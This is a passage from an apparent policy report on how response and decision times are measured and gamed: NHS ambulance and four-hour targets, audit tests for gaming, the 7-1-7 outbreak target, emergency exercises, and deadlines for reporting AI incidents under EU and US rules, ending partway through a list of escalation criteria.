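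Some of these tactics may have helped patients, since a paramedic in a car can restart a heart and sending a vehicle early saves time if the call turns out to be serious. But a vehicle sent unnecessarily was unavailable to other patients. The National Audit Office's *Transforming NHS ambulance services* links the focus on speed to both faster responses and millions of unnecessary ambulance journeys.

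### The 2017 redesign

In 2017, England's Ambulance Response Programme replaced the eight-minute target and sorted calls into new categories. Call handlers previously had up to 60 seconds to assess a call, according to *What's next for England's ambulance services*. Under the new rules, they first ask a few questions to identify the most urgent cases, for which the clock starts within 30 seconds. For other calls, they have up to 240 seconds to decide what to send before the clock starts.

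| Category | Mean response | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 1: life-threatening | 7 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 2: emergency, such as a suspected stroke | 18 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 3: urgent | No standard | 2 hours |
| 4: less urgent | No standard | 3 hours |

The new standards remove the reward for changing 8:01 to 7:59, because two seconds barely affect a mean. A patient left waiting for three hours now counts for much more than one reached a minute late. England has more than 80,000 category 1 incidents a month, so chance affects the mean much less than it would in a small set of incidents.

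The evidence is stronger for the extra assessment time than for the new categories. *Ambulance Response Programme Evaluation of Phase 1 and Phase 2* (Turner, Jacques and colleagues, 2017) compared services that piloted the longer assessment with others that did not, before and after the change. Of 30 indicators, 23 improved. The share of "Red 2" calls (serious, but less urgent than the top group) that services reached within 8 minutes rose by 6.6%. The researchers estimated that the change could free about 10,200 vehicle responses a week across England, and found no serious incidents linked to it.

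Starting the clock later can improve recorded times even if nobody arrives sooner, which was the auditors' objection in 2006. The researchers therefore excluded effects that followed inevitably from the extra assessment time. A change in the clock also does not easily explain the savings in vehicles. A late start is much less of a problem when every service follows the same published rule and someone also reports the patient's full wait.

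NHS England's *Ambulance Response Programme Review* (2018) reported the full wait from the moment the call connected. The response-time clock started on average 27 seconds into a category 1 call and 2 minutes into a category 2 call. For most callers, the time until help arrived had hardly changed.

Three services tried the new categories, without a comparison group. The share of calls that required an 8-minute response fell from about half under the old system to between 6% and 11%. Turner and colleagues said they could not tell whether the new model was better or worse than the old one. The incentive to reclassify calls remains, because moving a slow category 1 call into category 2 improves the average for both.

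England has not met the new 7-minute standard for the mean category 1 response time since April 2021, but it has met the 15-minute standard for the 90th percentile every month since December 2024. NHS England's *Statistical Note* (2026) for June gives a mean of 8 minutes 5 seconds and a 90th percentile of 14 minutes 25 seconds. The mean was slightly better in March, at 7 minutes 46 seconds, according to that month's *Statistical Note* (2026).

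NHS England has temporarily relaxed the 18-minute standard for category 2 ambulance calls to 30 minutes. The mean response time was 32 minutes 43 seconds in December 2025, according to NHS Providers, and 29 minutes 13 seconds in May 2026, according to the NHS Alliance's *NHS Activity Tracker* (2026). The May result meets the temporary target but is more than 11 minutes slower than the original standard.

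### The four-hour target in emergency departments

By the end of 2004, hospitals in England had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the required share to 95% in 2010. Locker and Mason's *Analysis of the distribution of time that patients spend in emergency departments* (2005) found a peak in departures in the last 20 minutes before the limit, which was especially clear among admitted patients.

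This peak is weaker evidence of false records than the one for ambulances. Doctors and managers can decide when a patient leaves, so a rush of departures at 3 hours 50 minutes may be entirely real. Those departures may be good or bad for patients. A senior doctor may finally make an overdue decision, or a nurse may move someone to a ward before the tests are finished.

Hospitals could also stop the clock without finishing a patient's care, for example by moving the patient to an observation unit next door. The move is useful for a patient who needs several hours of monitoring, but it only reclassifies one who is still waiting for the same doctor. Bevan and Hamblin describe hospitals that instead delayed the start of the clock by keeping patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. This improved the hospitals' results but tied up ambulances that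 had their own target to meet.

Departments could also game the target by improving only while they were being measured. In 2003 the government assessed them on a single week in March, which they knew about in advance. About two-thirds of the departments in a British Medical Association survey made temporary arrangements for that week, such as hiring extra staff. Patients did get faster care that week, but the results were poor evidence of performance during the rest of the year.

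None of this means that the target failed. Kelman and Friedman, in a study first circulated in 2007, found large reductions in waiting times and no evidence of the harmful side effects they tested for. The most striking evidence of a benefit comes from Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*. They used the peak itself to estimate what the target did to patients:

1. They took the distribution of waiting times in English hospitals and left out a window around four hours.
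2. They used the waits outside the window to estimate what the distribution inside it would have looked like without the target. The difference shows how many patients left earlier than they otherwise would have.
3. They used the relationship between waits and outcomes outside the window to predict the average death rate inside it.
4. They compared the prediction with the actual death rate of everyone in the window. Averaging over the whole window matters because the target changes which patients leave just before four hours and which leave just after.

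The researchers estimated that the target shortened the affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes and reduced deaths within 30 days by about 14%. Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more patients. The researchers attribute the lower death rate mainly to shorter waits, because the reduction varied across patient types and levels of crowding in a way that did not match the extra admissions.

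False departure times could produce a peak but would not reduce deaths, so the mortality result is good evidence that at least part of the speed-up was real. The main weakness is that the method assumes the target did not affect patients outside the window. If doctors left a patient who had waited two hours to treat one who had waited nearly four, any harm to the first patient would fall outside the window and distort the prediction for patients inside it. There was no comparison group of English hospitals without the target.

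Simon Jones and colleagues (2022) studied admitted patients in England and estimated one extra death within 30 days for every 82 patients whose move to a ward was delayed until 6 to 8 hours after arrival. The study did not test the target, and patients with complicated illnesses may both wait longer and be more likely to die. Still, it makes a benefit from shorter waits more plausible, even if 14% seems surprisingly large for 20 minutes.

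New Zealand introduced a similar target in 2009, with a limit of six hours for 95% of patients. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Peter Jones and colleagues, 2020) examined four sites using records of patients' stays, surveys and 68 interviews. All four sites stopped the clock early or moved patients to short-stay units to avoid exceeding the limit. Gaming increased as hospitals opened or expanded these units, and nobody independently checked the recorded times. The researchers attributed high levels of gaming more to senior managers' strategies than to frontline staff's motives.

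A longer limit therefore did not prevent gaming. However, an earlier evaluation led by Peter Jones found fewer deaths among emergency patients than previous trends had predicted. Factors other than the target may have contributed to this difference.

### Tests an auditor can run

The quickest test for gaming is to count events on each side of the limit. In a hypothetical month, an ambulance service receives 2,000 category A calls and records 1,520 responses within 8 minutes, or 76%. An auditor groups the times near the limit into half-minute bands and fits a straight line to the counts in the five bands furthest from the limit.

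| Response time | Recorded calls | Expected from the line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00–6:29 | 101 | 100 | +1 |
| 6:30–6:59 | 94 | 95 | −1 |
| 7:00–7:29 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 7:30–7:59 | 125 | 85 | +40 |
| 8:00–8:29 | 47 | 80 | −33 |
| 8:30–8:59 | 68 | 75 | −7 |
| 9:00–9:29 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 9:30–9:59 | 65 | 65 | 0 |

There are 40 more calls than expected just before the limit and 40 fewer just after, as would happen if staff had recorded 40 late calls as on time. Excluding those calls, the service reached 1,480 in time, or 74%, which is below the 75% target. Chance is unlikely to explain the excess, because a count that averages 85 typically varies by about 9 (its square root), and 40 is more than four times that.

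The Commission for Health Improvement instead fitted its line to the calls between 7:01 and 8:00 and predicted the number in the next minute. In most of the cases it judged significant, the actual number fell outside the 95% prediction interval. This method detects a sudden drop well, but it can exaggerate how many calls are missing because altered calls end up in the minute used to fit the line. Leaving out the bands on both sides of the limit when fitting the line gives a better estimate of the number moved.

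An auditor who finds a spike at the target time should check for an innocent cause before accusing anyone. At one service, staff often rounded times to the nearest minute, which produced a spike at every minute, so the spike at 8 minutes was not in itself evidence of gaming. A histogram of response times also doesn't detect late clock starts or reclassified calls, which need other tests.

Independent timestamps help auditors tell faster responses from false records. An auditor can compare an ambulance's recorded times with the telephone exchange's log and the vehicle's satellite position, and an emergency department's recorded departure times with the ward's records of when patients arrived. The sample should include events just inside the time limit and events far from it. Careless mistakes should lengthen times about as often as they shorten them, so if nearly all the errors near the limit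 make the response look faster, carelessness is not a good explanation. Software that keeps the original entry and logs each change makes these checks much easier.

**Shifts between categories** show up in monthly counts. A sudden fall in category A calls needs an explanation if total calls are steady, and so does a category A share far from that of similar services. A more direct test is to list every call whose category changed after the vehicle arrived, then compare late calls with punctual ones. If staff downgraded 12% of late calls and 1% of punctual ones, medical judgement probably wasn't the main reason.

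**Delays after a missed limit** do not affect the pass rate, however long they last. The Commission heard that ambulance staff saw reaching a patient in 8.01 minutes as a failure even if the patient lived. This gives a manager a reason to send the next vehicle to a call that can still be reached in time rather than to one that is already late. Two services can both have pass rates of 75% even if one reaches its late patients after 10 minutes on average and the other after 25. England's 2018 review proposed counting the calls that took more than two or three times the 90th percentile standard, which would reveal the second service's longer delays.

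Patient outcomes are the best test of whether faster responses helped, but the test requires a lot of data. Bevan and Hamblin suggest checking whether crews restart more hearts as recorded response times improve. They cite a Scottish study of cardiac arrests in which 6% of patients survived to leave hospital. The study estimated that 8% would have survived if crews had arrived within 8 minutes, and 10% if they had arrived within 5. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6% to 8%, an auditor would need data on about 2,500 cardiac arrests before the change and 2,500 after it, so the test suits a whole country better than a single service.

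### Where 7-1-7 is exposed

The people whose work 7-1-7 measures usually report the results themselves, and most of the dates are easy to change. Each kind of gaming found in English hospitals and ambulance services has a possible equivalent in 7-1-7 reporting.

| What changes | Possible form in 7-1-7 | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded date | An officer backdates the notification | Phone logs and the time of the database entry |
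| Start of the clock | Investigators stop looking for earlier cases | How far back they searched, and what they found |
| End of the clock | A team marks an action complete after holding one meeting | Dispatch orders, laboratory results and treatment records |
| Set of events | Officials leave out a slow outbreak or leave its last date blank | All outbreaks in the surveillance system, including those with missing dates |
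| Order of work | Staff finish the seven actions and neglect those that are not on the list | Cases and deaths after the seventh day |

The start date is the hardest to audit because people can disagree honestly about when an outbreak emerged. The end date is more worrying in some ways, because most of the seven actions need only to have begun and countries decide which actions apply. If six actions are under way by day 6 and the laboratory result arrives on day 12, the outbreak misses the target unless an official decides that laboratory confirmation was not applicable. Officials should give a reason for each such decision, ideally under a rule for that disease written before the outbreak.

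A histogram is less useful here because the records are in whole days. For detection or response, an auditor could look for too many events at 7 days and too few at 8. But weekly reports and meetings can also produce a peak at 7 without any gaming, so it helps to check for a similar peak at 14 and to compare the results with those from before the country adopted the target. For the one-day notification limit, only two values pass, 0 and 1, which are too few to fit a line. Most countries also have too few outbreaks a year for a histogram to show anything.

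Thailand is an exception, with 1,299 detection times. Publishing the number of events at each delay would let outsiders test for manipulation. Thai staff entered most dates by hand, but Watakulsin and colleagues report no deliberate manipulation. They did not test for it, so their study can't rule it out. Half of the events with complete dates missed the full target, which makes widespread falsification seem unlikely. It is not known whether anyone has manipulated 7-1-7 records in other countries, and the Thai evidence suggests that such manipulation would be easy to miss.

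The incentives to game 7-1-7 are still fairly mild. The Pandemic Fund's framework counts how many countries have applied the target, so it rewards a government for using 7-1-7, not for meeting it. That could encourage governments to exaggerate their use of it but gives them little reason to falsify dates. Stronger incentives may follow. One Thai official told Watakulsin and colleagues that provinces might adopt 7-1-7 as a performance indicator, and a provincial manager's reputation would then depend on numbers their own staff supplied.

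*Civil Society Is Turning 7-1-7 Data into Advocacy for Faster Outbreak Response* (Oguntola and Ekeh, 2026) describes African organisations that use the bottlenecks behind missed targets to support requests for training, money and new policies. These requests are more persuasive when the response was late, so campaigners can benefit from a missed target. A health ministry that wants a larger budget may benefit too, particularly if it can blame the delay on a lack of funds. Auditors should therefore check whether delays have been overstated as well as understated.

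Attaching consequences to the target can still be worthwhile, despite the risk of gaming. Bevan and Hamblin argue that performance measures tend to work when they threaten the reputations of poor performers. In an experiment with 24 hospitals in Wisconsin, those whose results appeared in a public report made significantly greater efforts to improve than those that received a private report or none. The same threat encourages gaming, so Bevan and Hamblin want checks against it built into the system from the start. For 7-1-7, a funder should therefore pay for protected timestamps and an independent check of a random sample of outbreaks before it links any money to the pass rate. If the checks come later, the funder will not know how much of the initial improvement was real.

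## Measuring decision time in exercises

Most countries have enough outbreaks each year for an auditor to check a sample, but bodies that handle rarer events may wait decades for one. Nuclear accidents like Chornobyl and Fukushima are very rare, as the International Atomic Energy Agency notes, so nobody can estimate from real accidents how quickly governments would respond to the next one. An exercise replaces the real warning with a simulated one, and there is no argument about time zero because the organisers know exactly when they sent the message.

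### Which interval each exercise can measure

| Exercise | What happens | What it can time |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced contact test | Someone calls or messages the contact point without warning | Sending the warning to reaching a responsible person |
| Assembly drill | Staff report for duty, in person or online, but have nothing to decide | Receipt to convening |
| Tabletop discussion | People in one room talk through a scenario | Deliberation, if it runs in real time and requires a decision |
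| Full simulation | Staff do their real jobs, with their real equipment, in response to an invented event | Every step from receipt to start of action |

A tabletop discussion is good for finding out whether people know who is allowed to decide. It can't measure how long they would take to meet, because they are already sitting together, and many tabletop exercises also skip from one day of the crisis to the next.

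WHO's 7-1-7 Strategy Game is closest to this type. Players first choose activities that might speed up detection, notification and response, and assign a duration to each. They then face an invented outbreak of Sudan virus in Uganda and see whether their choices help. WHO tried the game on 23 February 2026 with staff who already knew the target, and planned to pilot it in countries later in the year, according to allAfrica (2026). Players may well learn how small delays add up, but the durations are their own assumptions, so the game can't show how fast a real ministry would be.

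### Does anyone answer?

*Live Operators Crucial Factor for Public Health Department Disease-Reporting Hotlines* (2008), from the research organisation RAND, describes the most thorough contact test, which took place in the United States in 2006. A RAND team led by David Dausey made 596 calls to 74 local health departments, in and out of working hours, with callers posing as doctors or nurses who had an urgent case of infectious disease to report. Timing stopped when the caller reached a professional responsible for acting on the report, and the caller then immediately explained that the call was a test.

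The median time to reach the right person was 8 minutes and the mean was 63, excluding the 51 calls that never did. About 75% of all calls succeeded within 30 minutes, the limit in federal guidelines, but only about 30% of departments met that limit on every call. RAND found that the odds of success within 30 minutes were about five times higher when a person rather than a machine answered first. Having a dedicated 24-hour line made no clear difference.

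Before the test, 30 departments had predicted that they would always meet the limit. Nine of them (30%) did, the same share as in the whole sample. This is a good reason to test a contact point instead of asking its staff whether it works.

The real situation was probably worse. RAND had approached 120 eligible departments, but 18 refused and 25 never responded to repeated attempts to contact them. Some of those 25 were probably hard for doctors to reach too. The departments that took part also knew that test calls would come at some point in the next few months.

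A contact test should record who answered and what they did, as well as when. HealthDay's *Local Health Agencies Faulted on Bioterror Response Times* (2005) describes an earlier round of calls to 19 departments, in which about 9 returned every call within 30 minutes. Only 2 met the full federal standards, which also require putting the caller in touch with someone who knows about the disease.

International contact tests are broader but less informative about time. Under the International Health Regulations, every country must have a contact point that WHO can reach at any hour. WHO's Western Pacific office has tested these contact points nearly every year since 2008 in an exercise called Crystal. Across the 16 exercises up to 2024, it reached an average of 99% of participants by email but only 64% by telephone, even though it invites countries in advance and accepts alternative numbers.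 In 2024 it reached 21 of 35 participants by telephone. The results also omit some contact points when they are busiest, since at least five countries missed the 2019 exercise because of measles outbreaks. WHO reports that 31 countries and areas, including Indonesia, took part in the latest round, in December 2025.

The Americas do better on a simpler test, the annual communication check. In December 2024, 32 of the region's 35 member states passed it, according to PAHO (2025), WHO's regional office there.

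Crystal's main indicators record whether a country replied, notified WHO or joined a call, but not how long it took. Notifications arrive by email, so WHO could easily publish the median time from the first message of the exercise to the notification. WHO (2025) also describes a four-hour, real-time exercise in South-East Asia about an invented food safety incident, which would suit this kind of measurement well.

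The IAEA's ConvEx exercises have three levels. The simplest, ConvEx-1, checks contact points that must be available day and night. According to the IAEA, a national authority and the IAEA's emergency centre have to make contact within a set time and confirm the registered contact details. ConvEx-2 tests whether countries can exchange information and arrange assistance quickly and correctly. ConvEx-3 is a full simulation. The one in June 2025, based on an invented accident at Romania's Cernavodă power plant, lasted 36 hours and involved more than 75 countries, according to the IAEA (2025).

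### Getting the decision-makers together

Once someone has answered, the people with authority still have to meet. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sets health departments a target of having staff chosen in advance to lead an emergency response report for immediate duty within 60 minutes.

The CDC's *BP10 PHEP Performance Measures Guidance* (2010) had separate measures for notifying staff and for assembling them. The notification drill had to be unannounced and outside working hours. The CDC later dropped the notification measure and moved several of its data items into the assembly measure. Recording both times is useful because, if a team takes 80 minutes to assemble, the remedy depends on whether the phone calls or the drive took an hour of that.

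A bigger problem is that departments reported their "best demonstration" for staff assembly, and their quickest time for a related priority goal. Suppose a department has an even chance of meeting the 60-minute target in each drill. If it runs four drills and reports the fastest, it has a 94% chance of reporting a success (1 − 0.5⁴). The fastest time shows what the department can do at its best, but it may do worse in a crisis. Departments should report every drill, including any they abandoned.

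### Why commanders delay

Deliberation is the hardest interval to measure. British psychologists who had watched emergency commanders for years noticed that the commanders often failed to act at all, and called the problem decision inertia. *Cognition in crisis* (Power, 2015) defines it as redundant deliberation over a choice "for no positive gain". A commander who spends an hour going back over the same options is showing inertia, but one who waits an hour for a test result that could change the plan is not.

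In the best-known study, *Decision inertia* (2015), Alison, Power and colleagues observed a two-day exercise with 194 participants from 14 kinds of agency, including the police, fire and ambulance services. In the scenario, two aeroplanes collided over a city, and one hit a block of flats while the other hit a power station. The agencies sat in separate rooms and communicated by typed messages, which they labelled as seeking information, a decision or an action.

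On average, each agency sent about 56 messages seeking information, 30 about decisions and 16 about actions. Five outside experts then picked six issues that had required agencies to work together. The researchers predicted that agencies would focus on themselves when an issue had no deadline, involved more than two agencies or lacked clear direction from senior commanders.

| Issue | Deadline | More than two agencies | Clear direction | Messages between agencies |
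|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing out resources | No | Yes | No | 8 of 42 (19%) |
| Sorting casualties | No | Yes | No | 10 of 24 (42%) |
| Failed phone and radio links | Yes | Yes | No | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Evacuation | Yes | Yes | No | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Site of reception centre | No | No | Yes | 13 of 22 (59%) |
| Handover to local authority | No | No | Yes | 14 of 18 (78%) |

The two issues with all three obstacles had the smallest share of messages between agencies, as predicted. But the four issues that involved more than two agencies were also the four that lacked clear direction, so the study can't separate those two causes. The local authority was already planning for the handover when direction on it came at the very end of the response phase, so the direction can't have caused the early planning. With only six issues, the overall correlation between obstacles and communication was not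 statistically significant.

The study also didn't time any decisions. Alison and colleagues inferred delay from the number and content of messages, and they acknowledge that participants may have thought the message system was mainly for requesting information. The study is therefore useful for ideas about what slows decisions, but it is weak evidence of how much those factors slow them.

Setting deadlines is the easiest idea to try. Of the four issues that involved many agencies and had no clear direction, the two with deadlines had a larger share of their messages sent between agencies, though not a larger number. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, suggests setting artificial deadlines or making unstated ones explicit.

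Another British exercise did record times. It simulated a chemical attack on an underground train, with more than 150 responders at three sites. Twelve researchers took notes, and some followed the liaison officers who passed information between sites, to record when each item arrived and when it went out. An item took an average of 31 minutes to get from one site to another. The slowest site, at about 45 minutes, was the police interview suite, where detectives were questioning three suspects.

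Police reached the train at 12:45 and launched their operation 51 minutes later. Their commander did not know whether the attacker on board was the fourth suspect they were looking for or whether there might be others. The fire service already had a plan to rescue the passengers but could not enter until police had arrested the attacker. More than 90 minutes passed before fire and ambulance crews got in. After the arrest, getting everyone out took less than 30 minutes.

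The fire service decided early but then had to wait for another agency, so a single response time would have made it look indecisive. Anyone timing an exercise with several agencies should therefore record when each one decided and what it was waiting for. The exercise doesn't prove that the missing information caused the whole delay, because no other team faced the same attack with that information.

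Organisers can make that comparison by running one scenario with many teams. In *Offence or Defence?*, 50 British commanders in 13 teams responded to the same simulated gun attack at a railway station. Organisers could give half the teams an explicit deadline, or an important fact at the start, and compare their decision times with those of the other teams.

### A protocol for timing decisions

A reliable timing needs a few rules, which the organisers should write down before the exercise:

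1. Send every message through a system that logs when it arrived and when someone opened it. Give each team the same messages at the same intervals.
2. Count a decision only when a person with authority chooses to act, to wait or to dismiss the warning, and either instructs a named person or enters the choice in a log. A choice to wait must include a time or condition for looking again.
3. Have two observers date each decision without consulting each other. Publish how often they agreed to within, say, five minutes, and let a third person settle the rest from a recording.
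4. Log each request for information, when the answer came and whether the plan then changed.
5. If the exercise ends without a decision, record "none by 120 minutes" or whatever the length was. Leaving out that team would make the others' average look like the result for everyone.

Two observers are necessary because people date events differently even with a written rule, as the sepsis reviewers did. The log below is from an invented exercise for a committee that can release vaccine.

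| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | The warning reaches the committee's inbox |
| 09:12 | The duty officer opens it |
| 09:50 | Enough members to make a decision have joined a call |
| 10:05 | The chair asks how many patients are in hospital |
| 10:25 | The answer arrives and matches the original warning |
| 10:30 | The chair says they will "probably" vaccinate |
| 10:48 | The chair tells the manager of the vaccine store to release doses |
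| 10:55 | The store issues a dispatch order |

The warning-to-decision interval is 108 minutes. The committee spent 50 of them waiting to meet and 58 deliberating. An observer who counted the chair's "probably" as the decision would have recorded 90 minutes, but under the second rule that remark doesn't count as a decision because nobody could have acted on it.

According to the request log, the committee talked for 15 minutes before asking its question, waited 20 for the answer and took another 23 to decide. Those last 23 minutes might be decision inertia, since members learned nothing new in that time, or members might have spent them working out where to send the doses. The recording would show which. If other teams got the hospital figure in the first message and decided no faster, the committee probably hadn't needed to ask for it.

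Speed should never be the only score, because a team might decide fastest by not reading the warning. The organisers should agree in advance which decisions would be reasonable given what participants know at each point, and report how many teams chose one of them.

### How exercises distort decision times

Most of the distortions make decisions look faster than they would be in a crisis. If members know the date, they keep the morning free, and the 50 minutes spent waiting to meet may shrink to five. English emergency departments similarly hired extra staff for the week in which the government measured them. RAND's approach is a reasonable compromise. Participants agree to be tested at some point within several months, and the organisers pick the hour at random, including nights and weekends.

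Compressed time is harder to correct for. On the first day of the aeroplane exercise, 14 hours of real time represented two days of the crisis. If a team argued for an hour, that could count as one hour of a real emergency or more than three. Neither is clearly right, because people talk at their normal speed but laboratory results and reinforcements arrive early. Organisers who want to time a decision should run that part in real time, even if they skip the quiet days before and after it.

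Senior people often send deputies to exercises. A deputy who would have to phone a minister in a real crisis may assume the minister's consent, or ask an organiser who replies at once. If the real decision-maker can't attend, the observers should stop the clock when the deputy would have sought approval and report the decision as untested. Alternatively, the organisers can include a real call to the minister's office.

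A wrong decision in an exercise also has almost no consequences. For *Redundant Deliberation About Negative Consequences*, Power and Alison (2017) interviewed 31 police, fire and ambulance commanders about what made decisions difficult. They link inertia to repeated thinking about what might go wrong. In an exercise nobody will die, sue or lose their job, so much of that worry disappears. Participants also expect the scenario to require action, so acting at once is a safe guess. Including false alarms helps with this, provided the organisers count needless action as an error. Asking participants to justify their decision to a senior colleague afterwards might restore a little of the pressure.

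Some distortions make decisions slower. People may be unfamiliar with the exercise software, though a short practice session beforehand should remove most of that delay. They may also request information because they think the organisers expect it. In one simulated emergency, staff at community operations centres decided quickly on familiar problems but delayed or never made decisions about people's psychological and social welfare. That delay may be realistic, since those staff would be just as inexperienced in a real emergency.

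Large simulations can be too tightly scripted to measure how quickly people make decisions. Romania's Valahia exercise in 2023 took 11 months to organise and involved more than 1,000 responders and workers over four days. The head of emergency preparedness at the country's nuclear regulator told the IAEA that the hardest part was keeping players to the agreed procedures, "with little room for improvisation". This is a sensible way to rehearse procedures, but if the script determines when someone orders an evacuation, the time of that order is a poor measure of how quickly they would decide in a real emergency.

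### What a few drills can show

A perfect record in a few drills is weaker evidence than it looks. If a body fails a proportion p of drills, and one drill has no effect on the next, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate compatible with a perfect record, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce that record only 5% of the time:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05,   so   p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
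```

| Successes without a failure | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A duty officer who answers ten out of ten test calls might still miss one real warning in four. In 30 drills, one failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate from about 10% to about 15%.

The same arithmetic applies to RAND's results. Each department received between 5 and 10 calls and had to answer all of them within 30 minutes to meet the standard. A department that answers 90% of calls in time has a 59% chance of passing with 5 calls but only a 35% chance with 10. Some of the departments that failed were therefore fairly reliable, and those that received more calls had more opportunities to fail. The share of calls answered in time, with a confidence interval, is a fairer measure of each department.

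The formula also holds only if the drills resemble the crisis. Thirty calls on weekday mornings give very little information about Sunday nights. In RAND's data, a call that went to an automated system outside working hours had about a tenth of the odds of ever reaching the right person. A body that expects warnings at any hour should spread its drills across the week and report the results for nights and weekends separately.

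Recording how long each decision took gives more information than recording only whether the drill met its target. If conditions stay the same, the chance that the next decision will take longer than all n earlier ones is 1 in n + 1. For example, if the longest decision time in ten drills was three hours, there is about a 9% chance that the eleventh will take longer than that. Organisers should therefore publish every decision time, not just the average.

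Full simulations are too infrequent to provide these numbers. The IAEA holds a ConvEx-3 exercise every three to five years, so ten would take 30 to 50 years, during which the staff and equipment would change several times. A contact test takes little more than a phone call, and weekly tests would produce 59 results in just over a year. Decision drills fall between the two in effort. A body could send its real decision-makers one realistic warning a month, at an unannounced hour, and record how long they take to decide. It would have 30 results in two and a half years, each taking perhaps an hour or two of their time.

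## Reporting deadlines and escalation rules for AI incidents

Even a body that drills every month can act only on the warnings it receives. Many warnings of AI incidents will have to come from the companies that build the systems, because they hold the logs. Lawmakers in the EU and the United States have given these companies reporting deadlines much like those for data breaches.

### The deadlines in late 2026

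The EU has two sets of deadlines. *Article 73* of the AI Act (European Commission) applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control critical infrastructure. The Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies to general-purpose models advanced enough to pose "systemic risk". In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models.

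| Rule | Who reports | To whom | What starts the clock | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National market surveillance authority (in some cases the EU's AI Office) | Awareness of a serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| EU Code of Practice | Providers that have signed it | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Awareness that the model was involved | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
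| SB 53 | Frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Determining that an incident has occurred | 72 hours |

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York entries are based on the governor's December 2025 announcement, which came before the law's final amendments.

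CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Code is voluntary. The Code's deadlines therefore bind only companies that sign it. Other companies still have a legal duty to report, but *Recital 115* of the AI Act gives the timing only as "without undue delay", with no number of days.

It is unclear whether Article 73 binds anyone yet. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives its start date as 2 August 2026. But a few days before that date, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act from the main high-risk duties, so a provider and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether the reporting duty was also postponed.

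Article 73 and the Code both allow reporting in stages, as NIS2 and DORA do. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report. Under the Code, a company updates its first report at least every four weeks and sends a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Code counts an incident as resolved once the company has adopted corrective measures, so the company largely determines when the 60 days start.

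### Deciding that an event qualifies

None of these deadlines starts to run until someone concludes that the law covers the event. The AI Act required the European Commission to publish guidance on this by 2 August 2025. The Commission issued a draft eight weeks late, on 26 September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

In that draft, the European Commission (2025) treats a malfunction as a cause if the harm would not have occurred as it did without the malfunction. Indirect effects count, so a system that misread a scan could have caused an injury even though a doctor chose the treatment. It is less clear how serious the harm must be. The law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* reports that, for environmental damage, companies should consider the baseline condition and the damage's duration, extent and reversibility. Two companies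 could assess these factors differently and start their reporting clocks weeks apart.

The two EU regimes also seem to count from different moments. Under Article 73, a provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in any event within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The 15 days presumably run while the provider is still investigating, since the limit would be pointless if awareness required proof of the link. They can also start, "where applicable", when a deployer (an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital) becomes aware of the incident. Under the Code, the time starts only when the company learns that its model was involved.

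Suppose that pumps at a water company fail on 1 June, causing a serious and irreversible disruption. The developer of the AI system that runs them learns of the failure on 3 June and finds on 12 June that its model caused it. Article 73 would require a report by 5 June and the Code by 14 June, so the nine days of investigation would count as delay only under Article 73.

The Code's deadlines are also hard to check. A first report must give the incident's start and end dates, the harm, the chain of events and several other details, but it need not include the date on which the company became aware of its model's involvement. The AI Office could calculate how long an incident ran before the report arrived, but it could not tell whether the report was on time unless the Code also required the date of awareness.

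### How long the recipient has

Most of these rules set deadlines for the developer but not for the recipient of the report. Under the Code, a company's first report must include any recommendations it has for the AI Office's response, but Commitment 9, which covers incident reporting, gives the Office no deadline for reading the report, meeting or answering. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to review developers' reports but sets no deadline for the review. The New York announcement promised annual reports from the new office and mentioned no time limit for responding to a notification.

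Article 73 is the exception, as it requires the market surveillance authority to take "appropriate measures" within seven days of receiving the notification. These measures come from EU product safety law and include withdrawing, recalling or banning a product that poses a serious risk. In the water company's case, an authority notified on 5 June would have to take measures by 12 June. The authority must also notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted.

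This seven-day limit is the closest thing in AI law to a limit on the warning-to-decision interval, and it too runs from receipt. However, it covers only action. If an authority decides that no measure is appropriate, the article doesn't require it to record when it decided, so outsiders couldn't distinguish a prompt dismissal from neglect. The article also sets no penalty for an authority that takes longer than seven days. The Code sets no equivalent limit for general-purpose models, whose worst failures could spread across many countries at once.

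### A test on ten incidents

A deadline is no use for an incident that the rules fail to recognise. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, looked for such failures in the rules as they stood in April 2026. They started with 27 features of incidents that AI laws or reporting systems in other fields take into account, and reduced them to eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

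1. Did AI help to cause the event?
2. Is it outside the scope of the rules, as military uses often are?
3. Does it belong to a short list that always needs escalation? The list consists of help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and loss of control by the developer.
4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, the assessor judges them together.
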